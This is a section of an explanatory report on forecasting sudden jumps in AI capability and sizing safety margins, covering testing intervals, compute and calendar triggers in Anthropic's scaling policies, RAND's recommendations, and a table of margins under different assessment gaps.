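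Checking such forecasts is slow, because a question about what happens after a breakthrough can be scored only if a breakthrough happens. At a 20% chance per half-year, a panel asked every six months would need about 25 years to collect ten results. The RAND review recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would at least show who forecasts ordinary progress well. But it also warns that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to unprecedented events, and that a question's wording can change the answers enormously. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

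### Scenarios

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, without necessarily assigning it a probability. The RAND review compares this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible, serious crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. For the next six months, an evaluator might consider an on-trend gain of 7 points, a one-off jump that raises the gain to 13, and a doubled rate that raises it to 14. The evaluator then checks whether the planned safeguards would be adequate in each case. The last two gains differ by only a point but need different responses, because only the doubled rate would continue.

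Scenarios can show how much a plan depends on warning time. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much lead time they thought they had. But scenarios can't produce a 97.5% bound, and people can easily leave out the one that matters.

### Shorter gaps and automatic triggers

The most obvious precaution that doesn't require forecasting a break is to test more often. The RAND review argues that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommends following several leading indicators in real time, more the way financial firms do.

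Anthropic's policy shows why this is difficult in practice. In its first year, the policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams wanted more time for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

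Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used two triggers for a full assessment: a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model, and six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the calendar trigger comes first. If the pace doubles, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and the compute trigger brings the assessment forward without anyone having to recognize the acceleration. The compute trigger would still miss the effect of a new training method if the company's estimate of effective compute didn't capture it. A trigger based on score gains would catch that effect, provided that someone tests each new model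 and the benchmark isn't saturated.

Full assessments under Anthropic's 2025 policy were also conditional on there being no break. Anthropic had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has worked under version 3.4, which requires a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used internally, it has 30 days from determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. That deadline doesn't limit how long the company takes to make the determination. These rules depend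 on Anthropic's judgement of what is significant, whereas the 2025 version used a fixed multiple of compute.

Version 3.4 also has a trigger for the rate of progress, which applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Because an expectation is enough, the trigger can in principle take effect before a break shows in any score. The baseline is the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, so one unusually slow year should not set it. If a risk report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must obtain an outside review.

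Triggers work only if people act on them. The RAND review recommends concrete ones, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But it is sceptical of "trip wires" that automatically lead to a policy response, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. These positions are compatible if a trigger only requires people to reassess, but its value then depends on how quickly they do so.

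### How large a safety margin must be

A safety margin is the distance between a model's measured capability and the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It has to cover all the progress that could occur before the developer next checks and responds:

time to cover = gap between assessments + delay in detecting and responding

In the worst case, a developer makes a large advance the day after finishing an assessment. Nobody examines the new model until the next assessment, and completing that assessment and strengthening the safeguards take more time. The table extends the mixture model to different periods, with the same illustrative inputs: a trend of 14 points a year, scatter that grows with the square root of time, and a 20% chance of a break in each half-year.

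| Gap between assessments | Delay | Margin with no break | Margin allowing for a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 12.7 | 21.3 |
| 3 months | 2 months | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 5.6 | 10.8 |

With a two-month delay, testing every three months instead of every six reduces the margin by 5.7 points if breaks are possible. Anthropic faced this choice in 2024. On these numbers, testing every three months is better unless the rush causes testers to underestimate a model by more than 5.7 points. Shortening the delay by a month reduces the margin as much as shortening the gap between tests by a month, and doesn't require more frequent tests.

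Even frequent testing requires a margin. It limits how long a faster trend can go unnoticed and how many chances there are for a break between tests, but a single jump can still exceed the margin on the first day after a test. The margin also has to allow for error in the last measurement. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends 3.3 points above its central score.

Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer in scaling. If ninefold growth in effective compute adds 14 points, sixfold growth adds about 11.4. That buffer would cover a three-month gap and a two-month delay if the trend held, but not if a break were possible. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions across the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates in one area of testing. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved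 smoothly with scale, which again assumes that the trend will hold.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used an easier test as a warning. Anthropic would treat a model as below both of its thresholds for automated AI research as long as the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This kind of margin doesn't depend on a capability index, but it stops being useful once models pass the easier test. Within seven months of the policy taking effect, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, by METR's estimates.

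### The cost of a wide bound

A margin of 21.3 points equals about 18 months of progress at 14 points a year, so a developer that used it would need its safeguards ready that long before the trend line reached the threshold. When a 97.5% bound only just touches the threshold, the chance of crossing it before the next check is 2.5%, so 39 out of 40 such alarms would not be followed by a crossing in that time. An alarm can be justified even if no crossing follows, but people who see many such alarms may stop responding.

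The possibility of a break also makes the bound rise faster as the confidence level increases. Moving from a 90% to a 97.5% bound adds one point if there is no break (from 8.9 to 9.9), but almost seven if there is a 20% chance of one (from 10.9 to 17.6). An evaluator therefore has to decide how harmful a failure would be before choosing the confidence level. For a catastrophic risk, 97.5% may be too low, and a 99% bound would be about 22 points.

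The RAND review lists the drawbacks of preparing too early. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups, restrictions can get in the way of defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research never attempted. The argument that catastrophe would be worse than any of this can justify almost unlimited precaution. RAND therefore favours measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as skilled evaluators and better monitoring. These would also shorten the detection delay and reduce the margin everyone needs.

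A bound can eventually become so loose that it exceeds the danger threshold for every frontier model, and then it no longer helps a developer decide which ones need stronger safeguards. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. It said in February 2026 that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.
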